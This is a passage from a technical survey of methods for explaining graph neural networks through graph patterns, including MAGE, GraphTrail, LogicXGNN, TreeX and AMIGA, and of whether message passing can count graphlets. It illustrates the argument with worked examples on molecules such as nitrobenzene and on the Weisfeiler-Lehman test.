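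They then applied it to brain scans of 871 people, 403 of whom had autism. Each graph had 110 brain regions as nodes and kept the strongest 10% of the connections between them. The classifier was right for 68.5% of the people in the test set. Always answering "no autism" would be right for 53.7% of the whole dataset, so GraphSHAP was explaining a fairly weak classifier.

Perotti and colleagues extracted ten motifs from the data and examined two people with autism. For the first, the main reason for the classification was the *absence* of one motif, and the highest score was about 0.02. For the second, several motifs mattered, some in opposite directions, but the highest score was only 0.0004.

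They take the smaller scores to mean that the classifier was less confident about the second person. This doesn't follow, because a Shapley value measures how much a motif contributes to the output, and a classifier can be very confident for reasons unrelated to the ten motifs. A score of 0.0004 is 0.04 percentage points of probability. A safer conclusion is that these motifs don't explain the second classification.

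In an extended list of 100 motifs, only a few had large average scores over the whole dataset. The motif whose absence mattered most for the first person ranked first. Another motif, which was important for the second person, had almost no effect overall. Scores for the same connections can be added up across people because the nodes have fixed identities. This doesn't work directly for molecules, because the fifth atom in one molecule doesn't correspond to the fifth atom in another.

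### MAGE

*MAGE* (Yu and Gao, 2024), which appeared at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025, uses motifs to explain a whole class of molecules. Like XGNN and GNNInterpreter, it constructs new graphs that the GNN assigns to the class with high confidence. XGNN adds one atom at a time and often produces malformed rings, whereas MAGE adds complete rings.

It begins by cutting every molecule in the dataset into motifs. An attention layer like the one in MotifExplainer then gives motif $p$ a weight $\alpha_{pk}$ in each molecule $k$. To get the motif's score for class $r$, MAGE multiplies these weights by the GNN's class probabilities $P_{kr}$ and averages over the $n_p$ molecules that contain the motif:

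$$S_{pr} = \frac{1}{n_p} \sum_k \alpha_{pk} P_{kr}$$

If a motif has weights of 0.5 and 0.2 in the two molecules that contain it, and their mutagen probabilities are 0.9 and 0.4, its score for the mutagenic class is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4)/2, or 0.265. MAGE keeps the motifs that score above a threshold and trains a generator to connect them. At each step, the generator lists the possible ways to attach neighbouring motifs, discards those that are chemically impossible and uses the GNN to rank the rest.

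Yu and Gao tested MAGE on six molecular datasets. On the dataset of 4,337 molecules, all the molecules MAGE generated were chemically valid, compared with about 30% for XGNN and 16% for GNNInterpreter. The GNN gave MAGE's molecules an average probability of 0.996 for the intended class, compared with 0.941 for XGNN's and 0.924 for GNNInterpreter's. MAGE took nine minutes to train and then about 0.003 seconds per molecule, while XGNN took 54 seconds per molecule.

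These figures show that the generator works, but they aren't strong evidence that it explains the GNN. Discarding impossible combinations is bound to raise validity, and ranking the rest with the GNN is bound to raise the class probability. A simpler version, which chose motifs by passing each one through the GNN on its own, reached 0.989, so the attention step added less than 0.01.

The list of motifs is also very long. MAGE kept 1,206 motifs for the mutagenic class at the threshold that gave the best results, and still kept 1,073 at twice that threshold. A motif can also score highly without distinguishing the classes. Suppose that a benzene ring has an average weight of 0.5 and that the GNN's predictions for the molecules containing it average 0.5 for each class. If the weights and predictions are unrelated, the ring scores 0.25 for both classes, well above the threshold of 0.10. A contrasting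 explanation would leave the ring out because it scores the same for both.

### Nitrobenzene and vitamin B3

The clearest advantage of motifs over the graphlets in GNNAnatomy is that motifs can have labels. Without atom types, a nitro group and the atom it is attached to are a star with three arms. Nitrobenzene contains two such stars if hydrogens are left out, one centred on the nitrogen and the other on the ring carbon next to it. With hydrogens it contains seven, because every ring carbon then has three neighbours. The star's frequency can't show which of them is the nitro group.

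Lu and colleagues leave features to other methods because they think explaining a GNN depends mainly on understanding graph structure. Separating structure from features can also show how much a network can do with structure alone, as in their MUTAG experiment.

The argument is sound for that network. A network that never receives atom types gives the same output for any two molecules with the same shape, so an unlabelled pattern leaves out nothing the network could have used. A labelled motif such as the nitro group would be misleading, because it would imply that the network can distinguish that group from others with the same shape.

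The networks in the MotifExplainer and MAGE experiments did receive atom types. Without hydrogens, nitrobenzene and nicotinic acid are both a six-atom ring attached to an atom with two further neighbours. They have the same shape, so every graphlet has the same frequency in both, but their atom types are arranged differently. The two oxygens are bonded to the nitrogen in nitrobenzene, but to a carbon in nicotinic acid, where the nitrogen is part of the ring.

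A GNN that uses atom types can distinguish the two after one round of message passing, because the nitrogen receives messages from two oxygens in one molecule and only from carbons in the other. Suppose it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being mutagenic. A surrogate that receives only graphlet frequencies has to give both molecules the same probability, even with more training data or larger graphlets, so it is wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them.

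Leaving features to a separate method doesn't solve the problem either. Nitrobenzene and nicotinic acid have the same formula, C₆H₅NO₂. One method could report that three-armed stars matter and another that nitrogen and oxygen matter, and both statements would fit both molecules equally well. The molecules differ in which atom is in which position, and separating structure from features loses this information. A labelled motif keeps it, and even a motif of one nitrogen atom bonded to one oxygen atom is enough to tell the two molecules apart, since nitrobenzene has two such bonds and nicotinic acid has none.

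An unlabelled star is a good substitute for a nitro group only if nearly all the stars at the ends of molecules in the dataset are nitro groups. Lu and colleagues give NO₂ attached to a carbon ring as one example of a distinguishing feature, but their unlabelled frequencies can't express it.

Graphlets could have labels too, but then there would be many more of them. According to Qian and colleagues, the six four-node graphlets become 201 patterns when there are three kinds of node. With four kinds (carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen), there would be 566, although many of those are chemically impossible. Motif methods keep their lists shorter by including only the patterns that their extraction rules find in the data. MotifExplainer's rule extracted 148 different motifs from the 4,337 molecules.

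A less drastic option is to add a few labelled patterns to the 29 frequencies, as Lu and colleagues did with the unlabelled six-node ring. One extra number for the nitro group would separate nitrobenzene from nicotinic acid. But as with the ring, someone would have to suspect that the nitro group matters before adding it.

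## The case for patterns the model itself uses

Researchers choose the 29 graphlets before they look at any network, and a program such as BRICS cuts a molecule into the same fragments regardless of which network is being explained. If the network responds to some other pattern, neither set includes it. Some researchers take their patterns from the trained network's own computation instead. Others build a classifier that counts patterns from the start, so nobody has to work out afterwards which ones it uses.

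### Rules over hidden activations

In many GNNs, a function called ReLU replaces every negative number in a node's vector with zero after each round. Each entry of the vector is then either zero (inactive) or positive (active). *On GNN explanability with activation rules* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) looks for sets of entries that tend to be active together in graphs of one predicted class.

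Their networks had three rounds and 20 numbers per node. For each round, their method, INSIDE-GNN, makes a table with a row for every node of every graph and a column for each of the 20 numbers. It puts a 1 wherever a number is active. An *activation rule* consists of a set of columns and a class. A graph supports the rule if the network assigns it to that class and at least one of its nodes has a 1 in all of those columns.

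There are over a million possible sets for each round, and many of the good ones are nearly the same. INSIDE-GNN therefore scores a set $A$ by how surprising it is. Let $P_{vk}$ be the estimated probability that entry $k$ is active at node $v$. At first, this estimate reflects only how often each entry is active overall and how many active entries each node has. The score is

$$SI(A) = \frac{\sum_{G} \max_{v} \sum_{k \in A} -\log_2 P_{vk}}{0.6\,|A| + 1}$$

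The outer sum runs over the supporting graphs, and the maximum picks the most surprising matching node in each. The denominator penalises long rules. In a small example from Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues, a rule with two entries matches two graphs and has 3.13 bits of surprise, so it scores 3.13/2.2, or about 1.42. INSIDE-GNN then subtracts the same rule's score in the other class, which is zero here.

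After choosing the best rule, the search sets the probabilities that the rule accounts for to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so another rule about the same entries at the same nodes would score zero. The search stops when it has ten rules for each round and class or when the scores get too low.

To check whether the rules capture enough of the network's behaviour, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues counted how many nodes in each graph match each rule, then trained a decision tree to predict the network's output from those counts. The tree agreed with the network on 98% of test graphs for BA-2Motifs, 87% for Mutagenicity, a dataset of 4,337 molecules, and at least 86% for each of the six datasets. The researchers also note that a rule found in both classes can still separate them by how many nodes match it. This supports one part of the case for graphlet frequencies, that how often a pattern occurs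 matters.

The search took three minutes for BA-2Motifs, almost 12 hours for Mutagenicity and about two and a half days for a dataset of large proteins.

A chemist can't interpret a set of active entries, so the last step describes the matching nodes in ordinary terms. The nodes that match one rule for the house class have two neighbours and aren't in a triangle, but one of their neighbours is. In the house, this describes the floor corners. The description fits almost perfectly, scoring 0.24 on a measure with a maximum of 0.25. But the first node of a two-node tail on a triangle also fits it, so the description doesn't show whether the network uses the whole house or only the triangle.

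Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues chose which properties these descriptions can use, such as a node's degree and its number of triangles, so the last step again relies on a fixed vocabulary. But each description has to fit a set of nodes that the network treats alike, whereas in GNNAnatomy it has to track the final output.

For molecules, the explanations were small labelled subgraphs instead: a nitrogen with two oxygens, a nitrogen with two hydrogens, and pieces of carbon rings. Several rules had the same subgraph, so either the network contains redundant entries or the subgraphs are too coarse to distinguish the rules.

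### GraphTrail

GraphTrail's patterns are *computation trees*, which show the starting values that a node's vector depends on after message passing. For two rounds, the node is the root, its neighbours form the first level, and their neighbours, including the node itself, form the second.

In the house, the peak's tree has two branches with three twigs each. A floor corner's tree has one branch with three twigs and one with two, and a wall-top node's tree has three branches. These three trees correspond to the values 11, 10 and 14 that the toy network produced after two rounds. In a 5-cycle, every node has the same tree.

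Two nodes with the same tree and the same features along it always get the same vector. *GraphTrail* (Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed using the trees as candidate patterns. A 25-node graph has about 33 million sets of nodes but at most 25 different trees.

GraphTrail gives each tree a Shapley value. The players are the trees, and a group's achievement is how well the network classifies the whole dataset when it pools only the nodes whose trees are in the group. If the network pools by adding, the graph vector for a group $S$ is

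$$h_G^S = \sum_{i \in S} n_i(G)\, h_i$$

where $n_i(G)$ is the number of nodes in $G$ with tree $i$, and $h_i$ is the vector that the network computes for that tree. GraphTrail computes each $h_i$ once and never has to repeat the message passing. In the toy example, leaving out the peak's tree lowers the house's total from 59 to 48. This isn't the same as removing the peak, because the wall-top nodes keep the value of 14 that they got partly from it.

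The achievement is also measured against the true labels rather than the network's predictions. A tree that causes many of the network's mistakes therefore gets a low value and may drop out, even though a full explanation of the network would include it.

An evolutionary search then combines the highest-ranked trees into a formula for each class, using AND, OR, NOT and exclusive OR. The search minimises the number of graphs on which the formula disagrees with the network, plus a penalty for the formula's length. Finally, GraphTrail replaces each tree in the formula with the neighbourhood that most often produces it.

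Armgaan and colleagues compared GraphTrail with GLGExplainer, which builds formulas from PGExplainer's masks. Their datasets include BAMultiShapes, which contains 1,000 random graphs with houses, wheels and grids attached, and NCI1, which contains 4,110 molecules labelled by anticancer activity. A BAMultiShapes graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of the three shapes. The table gives the share of test graphs for which the formula and the network predict the same class.

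| Dataset | GraphTrail | GraphTrail with random trees | GLGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| MUTAG | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| NCI1 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The random trees show that the Shapley values matter, since without them the formula does little better than chance on three of the datasets. But high agreement can be easy to reach. On BAMultiShapes, GraphTrail's formula agreed with a graph attention network on every test graph, but that network was only 50% accurate, so it was probably assigning every graph to the same class.

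For Mutagenicity, chemists have a list of eight substructures that together identify 75% of the mutagens. GraphTrail's formula covers six of them, counting two that are possible extensions of the structures it found.

Armgaan and colleagues point out two limitations of the formula. First, it only records whether a pattern is present, so it can't express that mutagenic molecules tend to have *more* fused rings. Second, different neighbourhoods can have the same tree. With two rounds and no features, a node in the middle of a long chain has the same tree as a node in a triangle or a 5-cycle. Replacing a 5-cycle in the formula with a triangle therefore wouldn't change how often the formula agrees with the network.

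### LogicXGNN

In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a more basic problem with GraphTrail's pictures. GraphTrail's program matched atom types to atoms by their position in a list, which could put a hydrogen atom inside a ring. On BBBP, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier, none of the structures GraphTrail displayed was a valid fragment.

LogicXGNN takes its patterns directly from the training graphs. It gives each node two labels:

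- a code for the shape of the node's neighbourhood, out to as many steps as the network has rounds
- a string of zeros and ones for the node's vector

To get the second label, LogicXGNN trains a decision tree that predicts the network's output from its graph vectors. The tree selects a few informative entries and a threshold for each. The network averages its node vectors to get the graph vector, so LogicXGNN applies the same thresholds to individual nodes. A *predicate* is a combination of the two labels, and it is true of a graph if at least one node has that combination.

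A second decision tree predicts the class from the predicates, which gives rules made of AND, OR and NOT. Further trees translate the zeros and ones into conditions on the input. For example, one predicate on BBBP holds in either of two cases. In the first, a certain position has exactly one oxygen, and at least one of four particular edges is a carbon-oxygen bond. In the second, that position has no oxygen, at least two of the four edges are carbon-oxygen bonds, and none is a carbon-nitrogen bond.

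Applying a threshold for the average to single nodes loses some information. Suppose the threshold is 0.18, and one node has a value of 0.6 while all the others have 0.1. The average is 0.2 in a five-node graph, above the threshold, but 0.125 in a 20-node graph, below it. The predicate is true of both graphs because each has a node above the threshold. The share of such nodes would distinguish the graphs, just as a graphlet frequency distinguishes one triangle in a small graph from one in a large graph.

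The shape codes can also distinguish nodes that the network represents identically. If all nodes start with the same values, the peak and the floor corners of the house have the same vector after one round, because each has two neighbours. LogicXGNN gives them different codes, because the peak's neighbourhood is a triangle and a floor corner's is a path. A rule could therefore include a triangle that the network can't detect.

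GraphTrail has the opposite problem, because its trees match what the network computes but a tree doesn't correspond to any single subgraph. Armgaan and colleagues describe this as a dilemma between patterns people can interpret and patterns faithful to the network's computation. The dilemma remains even when the patterns come from the network itself.

Geng and colleagues checked the displayed patterns against real graphs and measured how often the rules agreed with the network. LogicXGNN reached 85% on BBBP, compared with 50% for GraphTrail, and 81% on Mutagenicity, compared with 66%. They report the best result across several tree depths, which may slightly overstate the method's performance. LogicXGNN took about 10 minutes on Mutagenicity, while GraphTrail took five and a half hours. On 203,088 Reddit threads with up to 197 nodes each, LogicXGNN took a little over an hour and reached 87%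 agreement.

They also report that LogicXGNN recovers the true rule for BAMultiShapes, finding two of the three pairs of shapes that define class 1 at a tree depth of 5 and all three at a depth of 10. This is weaker evidence about the network than it appears, because the network was only 80.5% accurate and so wasn't following the true rule exactly. LogicXGNN also learns its rules only from training graphs that the network classified correctly, so these rules resemble the true rule more closely than the network's behaviour does.

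Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, object that LogicXGNN's subgraphs may include details specific to individual nodes. They look for a minimal set of node features enough to preserve each prediction, then learn rules from those sets. Their method applies to a simplified kind of GNN that classifies single nodes.

### From rules to class scores

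A rule that predicts the class doesn't show how close the decision was or how several rules combine. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate method, TreeX, that uses rules to reconstruct the network's class scores.

TreeX groups similar node vectors into concepts, represents each concept by an average vector and a typical subgraph, and learns logical rules about which concepts are present or absent. It calculates a vector for each rule from the vectors of the rule's concepts. For a new graph, TreeX adds up the weighted vectors of the rules that apply and passes the total through the network's original classification layer. GNNAnatomy's surrogate from September 2024 also reused its network's classification layer.

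The table compares how often the rules from the three methods agree with the network.

| Method | BAMultiShapes | Mutagenicity | NCI1 | Time for Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphTrail | 80% | 66% | 60% | 20,050 s |
| LogicXGNN | 83% | 81% | 74% | 610 s |
| TreeX | 89% | 80% | 74% | 30 s |

Lu, Mills and colleagues copied the first two rows from the LogicXGNN experiments instead of rerunning those methods on their own networks, so differences of a point or two mean little. On NCI1, even the best rules predict a different class from the network for one molecule in four.

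The reconstructed scores are accurate for simple data and less so for molecules. The average difference between TreeX's probability and the network's was 0.03 on BA-2Motifs but 0.21 on Mutagenicity. Removing a rule from TreeX shows exactly how TreeX's scores change, but when the difference is as large as it is on Mutagenicity, the network's own scores may not change in the same way.

### AMIGA

If a classifier is a sum of parts that people can interpret, an explanation doesn't need to approximate it. Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions*, propose such a classifier, AMIGA, which replaces message passing with graphlet counts. An earlier model of the same type, GNAN, represented structure only by the distances between nodes, so it couldn't distinguish some graphs that have triangles from others that don't.

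AMIGA starts with the same 29 graphlets as GNNAnatomy. It counts them in the training graphs and in 500 rewired versions of the training set that preserve every node's degree. It then keeps the graphlets that are significantly more common in the real graphs, after correcting for testing many patterns at once. It keeps four graphlets on Mutagenicity and 21 on a protein dataset. Counting all 29 in the Mutagenicity training set took only 0.15 seconds because atoms have few neighbours.

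This selection ignores the classes, which is the usual weakness of significance tests on motifs. It can also select a pattern for an uninteresting reason. The node degrees determine the number of three-node paths plus three times the number of triangles. Rewiring keeps the degrees, so it can add triangles only by removing paths. If the molecules have fewer triangles than their rewired versions, as is likely, the three-node path will count as over-represented.

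For each node $v$ and selected graphlet $m$, AMIGA counts the copies of the graphlet that contain the node. It then takes the logarithm and rescales it:

$$c_{vm} = \frac{\log(1 + h_{vm}) - \mu_m}{\sigma_m}$$

Here $h_{vm}$ is the count, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm over all training nodes. The logarithm makes the first copy matter much more than later ones. Going from no copies to one adds 0.69 before rescaling, while going from ten to eleven adds 0.09.

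These are counts rather than shares, so they avoid the reversal that Lu and colleagues found in their BA-House experiment. Attaching another house to a graph can't lower the house counts of the nodes already there, whatever other subgraphs the connecting edge creates.

### Feature, structure and interaction

AMIGA gives each node a contribution with three parts, or channels, and adds up the contributions. With $x_v$ for the node's features and $c_v$ for its graphlet counts, the score of a graph is

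$$s(G) = \beta_0 + \sum_v \big[F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v)\,B(c_v)\big]$$

$F$ is the feature channel, $S$ is the structure channel, and the product $AB$ is the interaction channel. Each of the four functions is a sum of one-variable functions, so a user can show each term as a curve or a short table.

Nitrobenzene and nicotinic acid show what the interaction channel is for. Leaving out hydrogens, they have the same atoms and the same shape, so the feature and structure channels are identical for both. They differ because the nitrogen and one carbon trade places. In nitrobenzene the nitrogen is the atom attached to the ring, which is in five three-node paths. In nicotinic acid it is in the ring, at a position in only three. The scores therefore differ by

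$$\big(A(\text{N}) - A(\text{C})\big)\big(B(\text{attached}) - B(\text{ring})\big)$$

Without a further condition, the channels wouldn't be unique. One could add 1 to $F$ and subtract 1 from $S$ at every node without changing any prediction. AMIGA prevents this by *centring* every function, or shifting it so that its average over the training data is zero. It averages within each graph first and then across graphs, so a molecule with 90 atoms counts no more than one with ten. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues proved that only one division into the three channels satisfies these conditions.

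The unique answer still depends on the choice of averages. Suppose carbon and nitrogen are equally common, ring and end positions are equally common, and all graphs have the same size. A nitrogen at an end adds 4 to the score, and every other node adds nothing. Centring divides these contributions as follows, with the constant becoming part of $\beta_0$.

| Node | Constant | Feature | Structure | Interaction | Total |
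|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen at an end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Nitrogen in a ring | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Carbon at an end | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Carbon in a ring | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Many people would call this effect a pure interaction, since it requires both the nitrogen and the end position. Centring assigns only a quarter of the effect to the interaction channel. It also assigns an interaction of 1 to the carbon in a ring, although that node adds nothing to the score. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues themselves switched to a reference point with zero features and zero copies when they compared AMIGA's channels with known effects in synthetic data.

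The proof also covers only each of the three channels as a whole. Within a channel, different sets of curves can add up to the same total, so the credit assigned to an individual graphlet isn't unique.

### A molecule with three bromine atoms

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues break down the model's score for one molecule from the Mutagenicity dataset. A positive score means non-mutagenic. The feature channel contributes −0.70, the structure channel 0.12 and the interaction channel −2.25. Adding these to the constant of 0.67 gives exactly the model's score of −2.16, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 that the molecule is mutagenic.

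Most of the interaction comes from three bromine atoms, which each contribute −0.64 through their combination with one graphlet, for a total of −1.92. The same graphlet has the opposite effect when the atom is fluorine. The structure channel is close to zero because the contributions of different graphlets and atoms mostly cancel out.

The bromine contributions combine the atom type with a graphlet count, so they depend on shape too. A user who saw only the structure channel would miss this and might conclude that shape hardly matters for this molecule.

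Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that these contributions aren't the causal effects of deleting a graphlet. In the house, for example, removing the base of the roof destroys the triangle, but it also changes how many three-node paths contain each node, from two to three for the peak and from four to three for the others. All of these changes would affect the score, but the triangle's contribution includes only the triangle count.

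### The price of an exact decomposition

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues tested the explanations on two synthetic regression tasks. The first is to predict the number of houses attached to a random graph, and the second is to predict the sum of the node features inside a single house. They ranked nodes by the size of their contributions and measured the AUROC, the probability that a random house node ranks above a random other node. AMIGA scored 1.00 on the first task and 0.99 on the second. GNNExplainer, applied to a GIN, scored 0.72 and 0.94.

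The tasks suit AMIGA because the house is one of its 29 candidate graphlets. The second task was also harder for GNNExplainer because the GIN it was explaining had an average error of 108, compared with 4 for AMIGA. Even a perfect explanation of a network that hasn't learned the task might not include the house.

The structure and interaction channels do help on different tasks. For counting houses, adding the structure channel to the feature channel reduces the error from 5.15 to 0.01, while adding the interaction channel doesn't help. For summing features inside the house, adding the interaction channel reduces the error from 450 to 10, while adding the structure channel doesn't help.

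On real data, AMIGA is usually less accurate than a standard network. The next table gives the classification AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. "Features only" means AMIGA with just its feature channel, which for molecules adds up one value per atom type.

| Dataset | Features only | AMIGA | Best black-box network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.755 | 0.828 | 0.868 |
| NCI1 | 0.642 | 0.768 | 0.868 |
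| PROTEINS | 0.649 | 0.733 | 0.811 |
| PTC-MR | 0.497 | 0.574 | 0.593 |

On Mutagenicity, a user gives up 0.04 for an exact decomposition, which may be worthwhile if a chemist has to check each prediction. The loss is 0.10 on NCI1, and it can be much larger when predicting a physical quantity. For the polarisability of small molecules, AMIGA's average error was 3.35, compared with 0.44 for a GIN.

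AMIGA's omissions probably explain part of the gap. Its graphlets have at most five nodes, so they don't include a six-atom ring. Each node's contribution also depends on its own atom type and the shape around it, but not on its neighbours' atom types. Pyridazine, pyrimidine and pyrazine are six-atom rings with two nitrogens and four carbons, and differ only in how far apart the nitrogens are. If hydrogens are left out, every position in the ring has the same graphlet counts, so AMIGA gives all three molecules the same score. A GNN can distinguish them after one round of message passing.

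AMIGA is therefore an option for someone still choosing a classifier. It can't explain a GIN that a laboratory already uses, because the two models may base the same prediction on different patterns.

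## Whether message passing can count graphlets

AMIGA receives graphlet counts as input. The networks that GNNAnatomy explains don't, so they can use the frequency of triangles directly only if message passing can compute it, which in general it can't. A network's output may still vary with the number of triangles because it depends on other properties of the graphs that correlate with that number. The network may also classify the graphs correctly using properties unrelated to triangles.

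### Colouring the nodes

The Weisfeiler-Lehman test, or 1-WL test, compares two graphs by colouring their nodes. If the nodes have no features, they all start with the same colour. After each round, two nodes share a colour only if they shared one before and their neighbours had the same colours in the same numbers. The test stops when a round makes no new distinctions. If some colour is then more common in one graph than in the other, the graphs are different. If all the colour counts match, the test can't tell the graphs apart, although they may still differ.

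On the house, the test makes the same distinctions as the toy network. The first round separates the wall-top nodes from the rest, and the second separates the peak from the floor corners. Message passing uses the same information as the test, so after $k$ rounds, two nodes with the same colour also have the same vector, whatever the weights.

### The prism and K₃,₃

A triangular prism consists of two triangles, with an edge from each corner of one to the matching corner of the other. K₃,₃ has two groups of three nodes, and every node connects to all three in the other group. Both graphs have six nodes and nine edges, and every node has three neighbours. The test gives all twelve nodes the same colour at the start, and they still share one colour after every round. In the toy network, every node's value goes from 1 to 4 to 16, so both graphs have a total of 96.

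Their graphlet frequencies are completely different.

| Graphlet | Prism: count | Prism: frequency | K₃,₃: count | K₃,₃: frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-node path | 12 | 6/7 | 18 | 1 |
| Triangle | 2 | 1/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Four-node path | 6 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-armed star | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2/5 |
| 4-cycle | 3 | 1/5 | 9 | 3/5 |
| Triangle with a tail | 6 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
| House | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
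| Two hubs with three shared neighbours | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The network can compute the number of pairs of edges that share a node, because this depends only on the degrees. Both graphs have 18 such pairs, which equals the number of induced paths plus three times the number of triangles: 12 + 3 × 2 in the prism and 18 + 3 × 0 in K₃,₃. The network can't compute how many of these pairs are in induced paths and how many are in triangles. Giving it the degrees as input, as Lu and colleagues did in 2024, doesn't help, because every node in both graphs has degree 3.

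Graphlet frequencies also fail to distinguish some graphs. The prism and the house have the same 29 frequencies, but a network can distinguish them after one round of message passing because every node in the prism has three neighbours and most nodes in the house have two.

The same problem occurs in real molecules. Decalin consists of two six-atom carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl consists of two five-atom carbon rings joined by a bond. Without hydrogens, each has ten atoms and eleven bonds, and the test gives them the same colours in the same numbers. Atom types don't help, because all the atoms are carbon. A standard message-passing network must therefore give both molecules the same probability of being mutagenic, although decalin has two six-node rings and bicyclopentyl has none. This matters for the MUTAG results, where the frequency of the six-node ring correlated with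 the network's output.

### What "cannot count" means

Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* that message-passing networks cannot count the induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes, which includes all 29 graphlets in GNNAnatomy. By their definition, "cannot count" means that at least one pair of graphs has different counts of the pattern but no message-passing network can distinguish them.

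We can build such a pair from two copies of the house and two of its nodes that don't share an edge, such as the peak and the left floor corner. The first graph connects those two nodes within each copy. The second connects each peak to the left floor corner of the *other* copy. In both graphs, each peak has two wall-top neighbours and one floor-corner neighbour, and the other nodes match in the same way, so the colours are the same. But the first graph has no induced houses, because each of its two separate pieces has five nodes and seven edges, one more edge than a house. The second still contains both original houses.

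A triangle has no missing edge to add, so the construction removes an edge from each of two copies and reconnects the ends across the copies. This turns two separate triangles into one six-node ring.

The result is different for ordinary subgraphs, which can leave out some of the edges between their nodes. Chen and colleagues proved that message-passing networks can count stars as ordinary subgraphs. The number of three-armed stars centred on a node depends only on its degree, so the prism and K₃,₃, which both have six nodes of degree three, contain six each. All six are induced in K₃,₃, but none are in the prism, because an edge always joins the outer nodes of two arms.

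Research on *homomorphisms* explains why stars are an exception. A homomorphism maps each node of a pattern to a node of a graph so that every edge of the pattern lands on an edge. Several nodes of the pattern may land on the same node. Two graphs are indistinguishable to the 1-WL test exactly when every tree (a connected graph without cycles) has the same number of homomorphisms into both. With hom for the number of homomorphisms into a graph, the number of induced three-node paths is

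$$\#\text{paths} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{hom}(\text{path}) - \text{hom}(\text{edge})\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{hom}(\text{triangle})$$

For the prism this is (54 − 18)/2 − 12/2, or 12, and for K₃,₃ it is (54 − 18)/2 − 0, or 18. The first two terms involve trees, so they are the same for both graphs. The last term involves a triangle, which the test can't detect. The formula for an induced pattern with $k$ nodes always includes the complete graph on $k$ nodes, which is not a tree if $k$ is at least 3, whereas the formula for ordinary stars includes only stars.

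Stronger networks can count more patterns. The $k$-WL test colours ordered groups of $k$ nodes instead of single nodes, and Chen and colleagues proved that it can count any pattern with up to $k$ nodes. Counting all 29 graphlets this way means colouring ordered groups of five nodes, and a 25-node graph has almost ten million of them.

A solution that needs less computation is to give the network the missing information. *DeSCo* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) first checks which edges belong to triangles, then learns separate weights for messages along those edges. In the prism, every node receives two messages from within its triangle and one from outside. K₃,₃ has no triangles, so the network can distinguish the two graphs. But the method relies on another program to find the triangles.

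### Estimating triangles from degrees

The theorem only guarantees that the network fails on *some* pair of graphs. Such pairs may be absent from a given dataset, and Chen and colleagues note that their theory can't predict average performance, so they also trained networks to count patterns in two collections of 5,000 random graphs.

In the first collection, each graph had ten nodes, and any two nodes shared an edge with probability 0.3. For the second, Chen and colleagues started with graphs of 10 to 30 nodes in which every node had the same degree, either 5 or 6. They then deleted as many edges from each graph as it had nodes, so the degrees varied, although they call these graphs "random regular".

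The table gives the error of the best of five runs as a share of the variance in the true counts, so always predicting the average count would give an error of about 1. The first three networks use message passing, while PPGN is as powerful as the 3-WL test.

| Network | First collection: triangles | First collection: three-armed stars | Second collection: triangles | Second collection: three-armed stars |
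|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.68 | 0.44 | 1.82 | 2.63 |
| GIN | 0.12 | 0.0002 | 0.47 | 0.0004 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.13 | below 0.0001 | 0.36 | below 0.0001 |
| PPGN | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

GIN counted ordinary stars almost perfectly, as the theory allows. It also explained 88% of the variance in triangles in the first collection, which may look like evidence that it can roughly count them. But a formula that uses only degrees does nearly as well. If $E$ is the number of edges and $P$ is the number of pairs of edges that share a node, the best linear estimate of the number of triangles in these graphs is

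$$\hat T = 3.24 + 0.3\,P - 0.72\,E$$

A third edge completes each pair of edges into a triangle with probability 0.3. In theory, this estimate leaves 15% of the variance unexplained, compared with 12% for GIN. GIN can compute both $P$ and $E$ after one round, so most of its success could come from degrees alone.

The GCN did badly even on stars. The theorem proves that *some* message-passing network can count them, not that every design can or that training will find the right weights. GNNAnatomy's network is also a GCN, although the 2024 versions received the degrees as input, which makes stars easier to count.

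Vieira, Silva and Ribeiro (2025), in *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation*, tested a related task on a much larger scale. Their networks predicted how over- or under-represented each of the eight three- and four-node graphlets was, compared with rewired graphs that had the same degrees. They trained the networks on graphs from 23 random and deterministic generators. A prediction counted as correct if all eight signs were right and the error was within a chosen limit.

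At a limit of 25% of the possible range, GIN and GraphSAGE were correct for all 349 test graphs from a generator that produces many triangles around hubs. Both were wrong for all 349 random regular graphs, where message passing cannot tell nodes apart. They were also wrong for all 349 Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every edge has the same probability. The theorem doesn't explain the failure on Erdős–Rényi graphs, because the 1-WL test can distinguish almost all large graphs of this kind. A more likely reason is that these graphs differ from their rewired versions only by chance, so getting the signs right requires nearly exact counts.

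Vieira and colleagues also found that predicting over-representation directly worked better than estimating the counts first. On real networks, the median error was 52% to 80% lower, depending on the graphlet, although the researchers approximated the count-based method's errors. The graph neural networks were good at identifying which generator a graph resembled. This suggests that they learned what is typical of each kind of graph and inferred over-representation from that, without counting graphlets.

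### Probing a network for squares

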